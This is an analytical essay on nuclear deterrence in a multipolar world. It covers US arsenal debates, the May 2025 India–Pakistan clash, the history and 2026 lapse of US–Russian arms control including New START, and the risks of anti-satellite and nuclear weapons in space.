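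Kroenig and Rosenstein (2025), in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, argue that current US nuclear forces are not enough to deter both Russia and China, and call for more deployed warheads and new regional weapons. The Bulwark's *Is the United States Ready for the Next Nuclear Era?* gives the usual reason: the United States must be able to absorb a first strike from one peer, retaliate, and still have enough weapons in reserve to deter the other. MIT Center for International Studies' *Trump's Nuclear Review* takes a middle position, recommending that the United States add warheads from storage, but only enough to cover the necessary targets, without trying to match Russia and China combined.

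Reif (2026), in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, sees less urgency to expand the American arsenal. An analysis during President Obama's second term found that the United States could meet its main targeting goals with about a third fewer than 1,550 deployed warheads, which leaves roughly 500 to spare. Covering China's new silos would take 640, so the shortfall is modest for now even under a counterforce strategy. It would grow if China reached 1,500 warheads by 2035, the high end of American projections. Building more American warheads could also prompt Russia and China to respond and cancel out the advantage.

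Acton's case seems stronger when the goal is to deter an attack on the United States itself. Whether allies would still believe American promises to defend them is a harder question. Supporters of counterforce hope that limiting the damage from a nuclear war would make those promises more credible, but a few hundred extra warheads would not reduce the damage to a tolerable level in a war with Russia, let alone with both Russia and China.

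Russia and China cooperate, and Russia has helped China with early-warning technology, but much of this debate goes further and treats them as one side. Asia Times reports that leaked documents show Russian worries about China reclaiming land in the Russian Far East that Russia annexed in the nineteenth century. If those worries grow, Russia may have to keep some of its weapons to deter China, and the United States would face fewer weapons than the two countries have combined.

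The build-up could also spread. India has reason to respond to China's new weapons, and Pakistan to India's. The Hudson Institute essay suggests that if the three largest powers each deployed about 6,000 warheads, they might discourage others from catching up. This applies Schelling's argument for large arsenals to newcomers, and it carries the same risk of accidents.

### Would more nuclear states make war less likely?

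Kenneth Waltz thought that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would probably make the world more peaceful. A new nuclear state would not need a large or sophisticated force, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying every weapon. Ziarnick quotes him as writing that "deterrence is cheap and easy while defense is costly and difficult". On this view, adding up the risks between every pair of nuclear states leaves out the conventional wars that nuclear weapons prevent.

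Scott Sagan argued that organisations control nuclear weapons and often fail to act in the state's interests. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it finishes its first bombs. They may leave missiles in vulnerable places out of habit. A new nuclear state might also have a weak civilian government, or too little money for the safeguards that the superpowers developed over decades.

Waltz's argument depends on how much nuclear weapons reduce the chance of war. If a nuclear war between two states would kill a thousand times as many people as a conventional one, nuclear weapons must make war a thousand times less likely just to keep the expected number of deaths the same. They may have done this for the superpowers, but there are too few cases to show it. Deterrence theory does not settle the matter either. Zagare (2023) complains in *Double Deterrence* that people starting from the same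 classical assumptions have reached opposite conclusions about whether more states should have nuclear weapons.

The strategist Paul Bracken thinks the world these two were arguing about has already arrived. His book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) describes a world with many independent decision-makers and several regional rivalries. During the Cold War, Moscow and Washington could restrain their allies, and Bracken compares losing that restraint to pulling the circuit breakers out of a wiring system. Ziarnick concludes from this that the United States should return to Kahn's goal of superiority. That goal was hard to reach against the Soviet Union alone, and against several powers it faces the parity problem.

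### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May attacked nine sites there, including two in the Punjabi heartland, which it had not struck since 1971. The two countries then exchanged drone and missile attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people died, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which compares the two governments' claims with the public evidence.

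| Event | Indian account | Pakistani account | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes on 7 May | Killed over 100 terrorists | Killed 40 civilians | Large numbers of terrorists were probably not there, because Pakistan expected an attack |
| Air battle on 7 May | Gave no figure for losses | Shot down six Indian jets | Supports up to four losses |
| Drones, 7–9 May | Pakistan attacked in waves and India replied in kind | Denied attacking India before the last night | Videos and debris show Indian air defences firing |
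| Strikes on 9–10 May | Hit 11 military sites, with limited damage in return | Did major damage at 15 Indian airbases | Clear damage in Pakistan, almost none in India |

Each government presented its own actions as a measured response, and both declared victory. Indian officials called the first strikes "non-escalatory" because they avoided military targets. Since Pakistan denied launching the first drones, its public saw India's reply as a new act of aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed the Indian account might have thought attacks on Karachi and Lahore were disproportionate to drones over much smaller Indian cities.

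The fighting fits the stability-instability paradox, since both sides used more conventional force than in earlier crises but stayed well short of nuclear war. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), which gives an Indian perspective, credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998. Both countries' nuclear postures also build in some time. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, also from the Nautilus Institute, points out that they would have to take several visible steps before a threat to use nuclear weapons became credible.

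The last night was more worrying. India struck Nur Khan airbase, a little over a kilometre from the offices that handle Pakistan's nuclear planning. India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan reserves the right to do so. Indian media reported signs that Pakistan feared attacks on its command system. That morning, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear decisions. Three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

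Waltz could point out that India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days, while Sagan could cite the false claims and misread signals during the conflict. A lasting danger is that avoiding nuclear war in one crisis makes both countries more confident. Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* notes that both sides believe their crises will not become nuclear, which gives each a reason to go further next time.

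Outside help also mattered. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief and then to India's foreign minister, and appears to have told the minister that Pakistan was willing to stop fighting. India insists that the two militaries arranged the ceasefire directly, over their hotline. If Rubio's calls made the difference, it was because the United States had influence with both sides and was not fighting. In a crisis between the United States and China, it would be hard to find an outsider with comparable influence over both.

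## What has arms control achieved, and why has it lapsed?

Between 1972 and 2026, Washington and Moscow always had at least one treaty limiting their nuclear forces or the defences against them. Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, they have had none. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, date the last such gap to the early 1970s, if a treaty on missile defence counts as arms control. It should count, because it dealt more directly with mutual vulnerability than any other treaty.

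### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain between the nuclear powers of the time and the other member states. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects these members' nuclear material to check that none goes missing.

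President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, which makes 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states. Twenty would make 190. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq was a member when it tried to build a bomb in the 1980s, and inspectors missed the programme because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. Since 1997 a stricter set of rules has let inspectors look beyond declared sites, but only in countries that accept it.

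It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because a government with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by joining. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used governments' records on other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with similarly inclined non-members. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

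This is decent evidence that the treaty has some effect. However, a government's record on other treaties may not reveal a secret wish for a bomb, and so few states have pursued one that a handful of cases strongly affect the result. American pressure also helped. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes largely because Washington, which protected them, insisted.

### Limiting defence to protect vulnerability

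On 26 May 1972 in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements limiting the superpowers' own arsenals. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. If 1,000 warheads survived a first strike, 900 would still get through even if all 100 interceptors worked, far more than McNamara had thought necessary for assured destruction. With 1,000 interceptors that each had an 80 percent chance of success, only about 200 warheads would get through, and the other side would want more missiles to make up the difference. The treaty was meant to remove that reason to build more missiles.

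Asking a government to limit its own defences was odd, and Soviet leaders at first rejected the idea. When McNamara argued for such limits at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defensive weapons save lives and that the limits should apply to offensive weapons instead. By 1972 Soviet leaders had changed their minds, probably in part because they feared losing a race to develop defensive technology.

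The treaty was also meant to prevent breakout, the rapid expansion of a small, permitted missile defence into a national one. A country might build interceptors quickly once it had a factory, but large radars took years to build and satellites could see them. So the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. It also banned the development and testing of space-based defences.

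The Soviet Union broke the radar rule by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. Otherwise both sides largely kept to the treaty for 30 years. The Americans closed their one site, in North Dakota, within months of completing it, while the Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow.

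A limit on interceptors that made them harmless to a superpower could still leave a smaller nuclear power with a serious problem. Britain could be sure of having only one submarine at sea, with 16 missiles, so it spent about £1 billion on decoys and other changes to get its warheads past Moscow's interceptors.

The other 1972 agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It did not limit warheads, so each side could still put several on one missile. Both more than doubled their long-range warheads over the 1970s, even though neither had a national missile defence to overcome. This counts against the theory that defences were the main cause of the build-up.

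### From limits to cuts

| Treaty | In force | Main limit | Main method of verification | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I | 1972–77 | Existing number of missile launchers | Satellites | Expired, though both sides kept to it |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 200 interceptors, later 100 | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II | Never | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites | The United States dropped the limits in 1986 |
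| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | The United States withdrew |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, satellites and missile-test data | Expired |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Inspections until 2020, and satellites | Expired |

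President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. Both governments said they would respect the limits anyway, and mostly did until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to abolish a whole class of missiles. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one in Utah. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit because finding a single missile proves a violation, so inspectors don't have to count them all. The treaty also helped crisis stability by removing American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet targets in about ten minutes.

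In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In a February 2026 speech, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that American missiles of the range the treaty had banned were close to deployment (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). The treaty would also have banned the launchers that the US Army has already taken to the Philippines and Japan.

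START I, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991, required the first big cuts in long-range forces. The Soviet Union broke up five months later, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three agreed to give theirs up and join the NPT. Russia and the United States both met START I's limits on time, in December 2001.

A second START treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With ten warheads per missile, either side could destroy the other's entire force with 20 missiles, but with one warhead per missile it would need 200, twice as many as it has. The ban would have greatly improved crisis stability, but it never took effect. Russia renounced the treaty in June 2002, a day after the American withdrawal from the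 ABM Treaty became final.

### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, set the lowest limits of any of these treaties. Its inspectors could visit bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. The host country could cover the warheads to hide their design while still letting inspectors count them.

The Federation of American Scientists' counts of nearly 1,800 deployed warheads on each side exceed New START's limit of 1,550 mostly because the treaty used a different way of counting. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs were stored for it, and did not cover short-range weapons. An official American report in January 2025 concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024 but had not gone far beyond it.

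Verification failed first. According to CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, the two governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of Covid. The United States proposed restarting them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin, angry at American support for Ukraine, suspended Russia's participation in New START. The following month, according to Isachenkov's (2023) *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, a senior Russian diplomat announced an end to information sharing on nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Moscow then clarified that it would still give notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States stopped its own data exchanges that June. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits until 2026.

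New START allowed only one extension, of five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Replacing the treaty would have required a new treaty or an informal promise.

### The disputed six-month understanding

Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides promise to keep to the main limits for another year. President Trump called the proposal a good idea but never formally accepted it.

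On the day New START expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that American and Russian envoys had negotiated a different arrangement in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. One source described a promise to observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while negotiating a new deal. Two sources warned that both presidents still had to approve it, and an American official called it a "handshake". The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed an "understanding" that both sides would act responsibly and begin talks soon. The White House press secretary knew of no deal, and Trump posted that experts should work on a new treaty instead of extending New START, which he considered a bad one.

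Twelve days later Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, denied that any "gentleman's agreement" existed. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that he considered the United States no longer bound by the limits. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), he also said the matter was "still in the President's hands".

These accounts are consistent if the envoys reached a draft that Trump never approved. The Kremlin could then describe an understanding between negotiators, while Yeaw could deny an agreement between governments. Later reports support this reading. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to keep the limits and that the two countries were not in dialogue. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*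 (2026) reported that Russia and its allies expressed regret in November that Russia's offer had come to nothing. Even if Trump had approved the draft, a six-month promise would have expired in August.

Both countries may have stayed near the old limits anyway. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as promising that Russia would do so only as long as the United States did. Nobody can properly check whether they have. Lewis and Stein point out that a submarine could return to port and leave with more warheads without the other side knowing. The two countries would also have no agreed way to decide which weapons count. Russia's Oreshnik missile, for example, is treated as intermediate-range or intercontinental depending on which is more convenient for Putin.

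### The case for letting New START lapse

DiNanno argued that the treaty covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only part of Russia's arsenal and none of China's. It left out Russia's large stock of short-range weapons and new systems such as the Poseidon torpedo. Yeaw divided the three countries' forces into six categories, long-range and shorter-range for each country, and said the treaty covered only two. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, also defends Trump's refusal to extend the limits. Trump's complaint that Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty was probably about the halt to inspections, according to Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*.

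The grid is accurate, but giving up the limits in two boxes did not create limits in the other four. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the limits ended. The United States would then have to deal with Russian and Chinese build-ups at the same time. The stronger argument for refusing Putin's offer is that it included no inspections, so the United States would have been relying on Russia's word.

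### A test ban that never took effect

A state that cannot test nuclear weapons will find it harder to develop new types. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that a 1963 treaty had allowed. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea announced a nuclear test between mid-1998 and 2025.

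The treaty's monitoring network already operates, but it can identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Yeaw cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 and said there was very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. The organisation that runs the network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were far below the 500-tonne level, so it could not determine their cause. An inspection might have settled the question, but none can take place under the treaty until it takes effect. China denies the accusation, and Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis".

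### How much of the fall did treaties cause?

The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen by 83 percent since 1986, from about 70,000 warheads to 12,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) says arms control treaties allowed the United States and Russia to make these cuts. That is a weaker claim than saying treaties caused the cuts, and several facts suggest that treaties caused less than half of the reduction.

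The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had shrunk by a quarter by 1986, although no treaty required cuts. The military was retiring old weapons it no longer wanted. None of the treaties in the table required either side to destroy any warheads. They limited missiles, launchers and the warheads deployed on them, and even the INF Treaty let each side remove the warheads before destroying the missiles.

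Some of the fastest cuts happened outside treaties. In 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge. These were political promises that neither side could verify. DiNanno accuses Russia of disregarding its promises, which seems too strong because outside estimates put Russia's short-range stockpile below 2,000 warheads today, down from well over 10,000 in 1991. Russia has, however, kept more of these weapons than the United States and modernised them.

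By a rough calculation, the treaties directly account for at most about 30 percent of the 58,100 warheads that disappeared. Under START I's counting rules, the two sides had about 20,800 long-range warheads in 1990, and New START's limits allowed 3,100. The 30 percent figure assumes that treaties caused that whole reduction of 17,700, but Russia would have made some of those cuts anyway for lack of money. In a briefing from around the time START I expired, Kristensen expected Russia to fall well below 500 missiles and bombers within five years, although the treaty allowed 1,600.

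The end of the Cold War therefore seems to have mattered more than any treaty. Treaties could still have large indirect effects. A planner who knows how many missiles the other side has does not need to prepare for the worst case, and a military is easier to persuade to give up weapons if its rival is visibly doing the same. These effects have faded. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023, when New START's limits still applied, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number of warheads available to the world's militaries grew by about 130 in 2025.

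### Why verification can be dangerous

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, which is puzzling if limits save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the obstacle is monitoring. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information could help a rival attack it.

Inspections must catch cheating without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable to a disarming strike. Suppose an agreement saves each side c, and inspections raise by x the chance that a rival could disarm the inspected state. If being disarmed would do damage D, the inspected state accepts only if c > xD. If inspectors miss cheating with probability m, and undetected cheating would do the other side harm L, that side accepts only if c > mL. With c at 3, D at 100 and L at 20, inspections must add less than 3 percentage points to the chance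 that a rival could disarm the inspected state, and must catch more than 85 percent of cheating. More intrusive inspections reduce m but increase x, so there may be no level that satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman traced this trade-off through three cases: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq's leaders, for instance, had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help the United States choose targets. The cases fit the theory well, but they do not show how often it explains a failure to agree, since sometimes a government just wants more weapons.

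The theory also helps explain the form of the Cold War treaties. Silos and submarine docks were already visible to satellites, so agreeing to limit them revealed little. Later, inspectors could count the warheads on a submarine in port without learning where it would patrol. Secure second-strike forces make arms control easier because they stay secure even under close inspection.

### Why China stays out

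China's main public argument is that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) also gives this as Beijing's reason for resisting Trump's proposal. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said in February that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the two larger powers had a special responsibility to cut first.

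This argument is self-interested but reasonable. An equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China deploy about 45 times as many as it does now, while a limit at current levels would make China's inferiority permanent. The American position is also reasonable. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, the Pentagon expects China to have up to 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030, and no agreement requires China to reveal its plans.

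China's desire for secrecy is probably the deeper obstacle. Inspectors would need access to its silos and to the storage sites where it keeps most of its warheads, and they might learn where it hides its mobile launchers. Inspections therefore pose a large risk to a state with a small arsenal and a rival that is improving its sensors and defences. If Coe and Vaynman are right, China could become more willing to accept inspections as its force grows. The Soviet Union also agreed to limits only after its arsenal had caught up with that of the United States.

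China has been more open to talks about reducing risk. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The diplomacy of 2026

The NPT's members meet every five years or so to review it, and the latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without agreement, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

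Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the deadlocks in 2015 and 2022. The treaty is still in force, and members expressed general support for it. But the attacks on Iran give other states reason to doubt that membership and inspections will protect them. The nuclear states' promise to disarm also looks weaker because France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal.

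On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In the last of its four short points, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits or timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

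Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but badly inadequate. In 2022, the same three countries, with Britain and France, had signed a stronger statement that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also held a regular dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament. As of December 2026, none of the three was negotiating limits with either of the others.

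### When agreements last

Arms control depends less on good relations than it might seem. Nixon went to Moscow to sign the 1972 agreements two weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships were using. New START's inspections, by contrast, did not survive the war in Ukraine. One reason may be that each side verified the 1972 agreements with its own satellites. Inspections reveal much more, but they need the host's permission every time, so an angry government can easily stop them.

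Bargaining also works better when each side has something the other wants removed. In 1981 Reagan proposed banning intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union, which had hundreds in place while the United States had none, refused. It accepted in 1987, after the United States had deployed its own. This is the best argument for the current American plan to build first and negotiate later, though Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then, and a different Soviet leader might have kept building.

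A two-country treaty is hard to keep when one of the countries is arming against a third. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of states such as North Korea, and China was a large part of its case against New START. When Britain, the United States and Japan limited their navies in 1930 without France and Italy fully joining, they included an "escalator clause" that let any of the three build more if an outsider's fleet threatened it. A new treaty between Washington and Moscow could contain the same kind of clause, raising the limits if China's arsenal passed an agreed size. The two countries would not have to wait for China to join, and China would know how large its arsenal could grow before both responded.

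## Do military satellites and weapons in space make deterrence steadier?

Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's compliance with the 1972 treaties without sending inspectors. Infrared satellites in high orbits detect the heat of a missile launch, and communications satellites carry orders to the forces that would retaliate. A state that can see no missiles have been launched has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and if it trusts its orders to get through, it can wait before giving them.

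Satellites can also make deterrence less steady. A Soviet warning satellite caused the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983, and photographs detailed enough to count silos can also be used to target them. The Space Review's *Space and nuclear deterrence* lists targeting and damage assessment among the ways satellites would help a country fight a nuclear war. Satellites have probably still helped more than they have harmed. Silos do not move, so each side would eventually have found the other's anyway, but very few other sources could show a president within minutes that a radar screen was wrong.

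Much of this benefit would disappear if someone attacked the satellites. Suppose leaders in a crisis think there is a 1 percent chance that a nuclear attack is about to begin, and then their warning satellites fail. If a nuclear attacker would disable the satellites first nine times out of ten, and the chance of losing them for any other reason is 1 percent, the chance that an attack is coming rises to 48 percent. In the earlier example of critical risk, that would justify a strike by a state with a 90 percent chance of disarming its rival, but not by one with a 10 percent chance. The loss of warning satellites is therefore much less likely to start a war between rivals with secure forces on Earth.

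An attacker might well strike the satellites first. Stein's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Soviet and Russian planners have treated destroying American satellites as part of the first attacks in a nuclear war. (LEO is low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km.) The Soviet Union had an anti-satellite system in service from 1978 to 1993, and the United States had a crude one in the Pacific after the Cuban missile crisis, but neither country destroyed the other's satellites. The Space Review suggests that both feared such an attack would look like the start of a nuclear war. Stein adds that, with New START gone, no limits remain on interfering with the satellites that monitor nuclear forces.

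### Is attacking easier than defending in orbit?

Brian Goodman, a US Space Force major, argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that orbit is becoming more offence-dominant. The term usually means that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, but Goodman also uses it where attacking is only easier than usual. Satellites cost far more than it takes to destroy them or jam their signals. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million shooting down one of its own failed spy satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. The 24 satellites needed for GPS navigation cost about $11.9 billion, yet researchers jammed a drone's GPS receiver at close range with a $420 radio.

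Goodman thinks cheaper launches also favour the attacker. A heavy American launch cost $11,600 per kilogram in 2004 and $1,500 in 2018. A state can use cheap launches to replace lost satellites, but its rivals cannot be sure that it won't use them to deploy weapons. Rivals face the same uncertainty about repair satellites, since a robot arm that can refuel one satellite could damage another.

The GPS comparison is misleading because the $420 radio blocked one receiver and left the satellites working for everyone else. The 2008 figure also depends on the target being expensive. The Congressional Budget Office assumed an average cost of $22 million per satellite in a missile defence. At the 2008 price, shooting one down would cost two or three times as much as building it, though part of that price probably covered one-off preparations.

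Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, uses classical military theory to reach a conclusion similar to Goodman's. Defenders on land benefit from concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies, and satellites have very little of any of these. Kleitz therefore recommends a "parallel offensive", in which a state defends itself by counterattacking immediately. This might be good tactics, but it would be bad for crisis stability, because a commander who has to counterattack at once has no time to find out whether an enemy disabled a satellite or it broke down. Kleitz accepts that an offensive advantage strengthens the incentive to strike first, and hopes that deterrence and arms control can offset it.

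The Space Review argues for restraint because an attack is less useful if the victim can replace what it loses, and because fragments from a destroyed satellite threaten everyone's satellites, including the attacker's. One piece of debris from an American test in 1985 came within a mile of the International Space Station 14 years later. A Chinese test in 2007 created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. According to the Secure World Foundation (2026), anti-satellite tests by four countries have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

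This restraint works best on countries that depend on satellites. China now has 1,506 payloads in orbit, according to the US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), so it has much more to lose than it did in 2007. Russia has less to lose. It made only 17 launches in 2025 and relies increasingly on civil and commercial satellites. For example, Russian private military companies have bought images from a Chinese company to support the fighting in Ukraine.

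Goodman and Kleitz seem right that a single satellite is easier to attack than to protect. But gaining anything from the attack is harder, because the victim can retaliate on Earth. A theory that treats orbit as a separate battlefield omits this risk, and a government that expected a war in space to stay there would overlook it too.

### The end of Cold War caution

States now interfere with satellites in ways that the superpowers would probably not have risked. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, Clayton Swope said countries are gradually losing their fear as they jam a signal, find that nothing terrible happens, and go a little further next time. Both sides in Ukraine jam satellite signals, and in January Iran disrupted the Starlink internet service by feeding its terminals false GPS positions.

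Some satellites have also started following others. The US Space Force says that Russia has put probable weapon prototypes into orbits matching those of American security satellites. In May 2026, Russia moved four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses. *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Russian satellite came within a mile of an American spy satellite in October. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation pointed out at the CSIS event that most public information on these encounters comes from American officials and companies, who say very little about what American satellites do.

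Jamming a commercial internet service is unlikely to start a nuclear war. But Swope doubts that there is a firm line between the satellites that armies use every day and those that support nuclear forces. This is dangerous because a state might blind a satellite to win a conventional battle while its rival sees the attack as the start of a disarming strike.

### Starfish Prime and the alleged Russian weapon

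Conventional weapons destroy satellites one at a time, so they are of little use against a constellation of thousands. A nuclear explosion could disable most of them at once. On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion caused electrical surges in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away. Electrons from the radioactive debris became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and formed an artificial radiation belt.

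*Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016) cites a 1963 review that lists six satellites damaged by these particles, at a time when very few satellites were in orbit. Alouette-1, which reached orbit in September 1962, was reportedly unharmed. Its designers had given it enough spare capacity to work even if its solar cells lost 40 percent of their performance.

Low orbits are much more crowded today. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) cites an estimate that X-rays from a one-megaton explosion would permanently disable at most about 5 percent of the non-military satellites there. The radiation belt would do far more harm, though its effects depend on where the bomb goes off. In the study's model, about 98 percent of satellites fail within a week of an explosion 300 miles above the South Atlantic, as Cole (2026) reports in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon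 In Space?* Replacement satellites could face radiation and debris for years.

The effect on nuclear deterrence would be smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Schneider and Süß (2025), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Space?*, note that American military satellites are protected against radiation, and that the satellites most important for warning and command are about 36,000 km up. The United States could probably still detect a missile attack after a nuclear bomb had made low orbit unusable. But the Pentagon is adding warning satellites in low orbit, partly to track hypersonic gliders. Using many cheap satellites protects the warning system well against missiles that hit one target each, but much less well against a nuclear explosion.

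The US Defense Intelligence Agency has said since 2024 that Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon. It repeated this in November 2026, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). Suspicion centres on Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 into a little-used orbit about 2,000 km up. Russia says the satellite tests how electronics cope with radiation. According to the Secure World Foundation, an American official replied in 2024 that the radiation there is too weak for the accelerated testing Russia describes. American media have reported that the satellite carries a dummy warhead, but almost nobody claims that it carries a real one.

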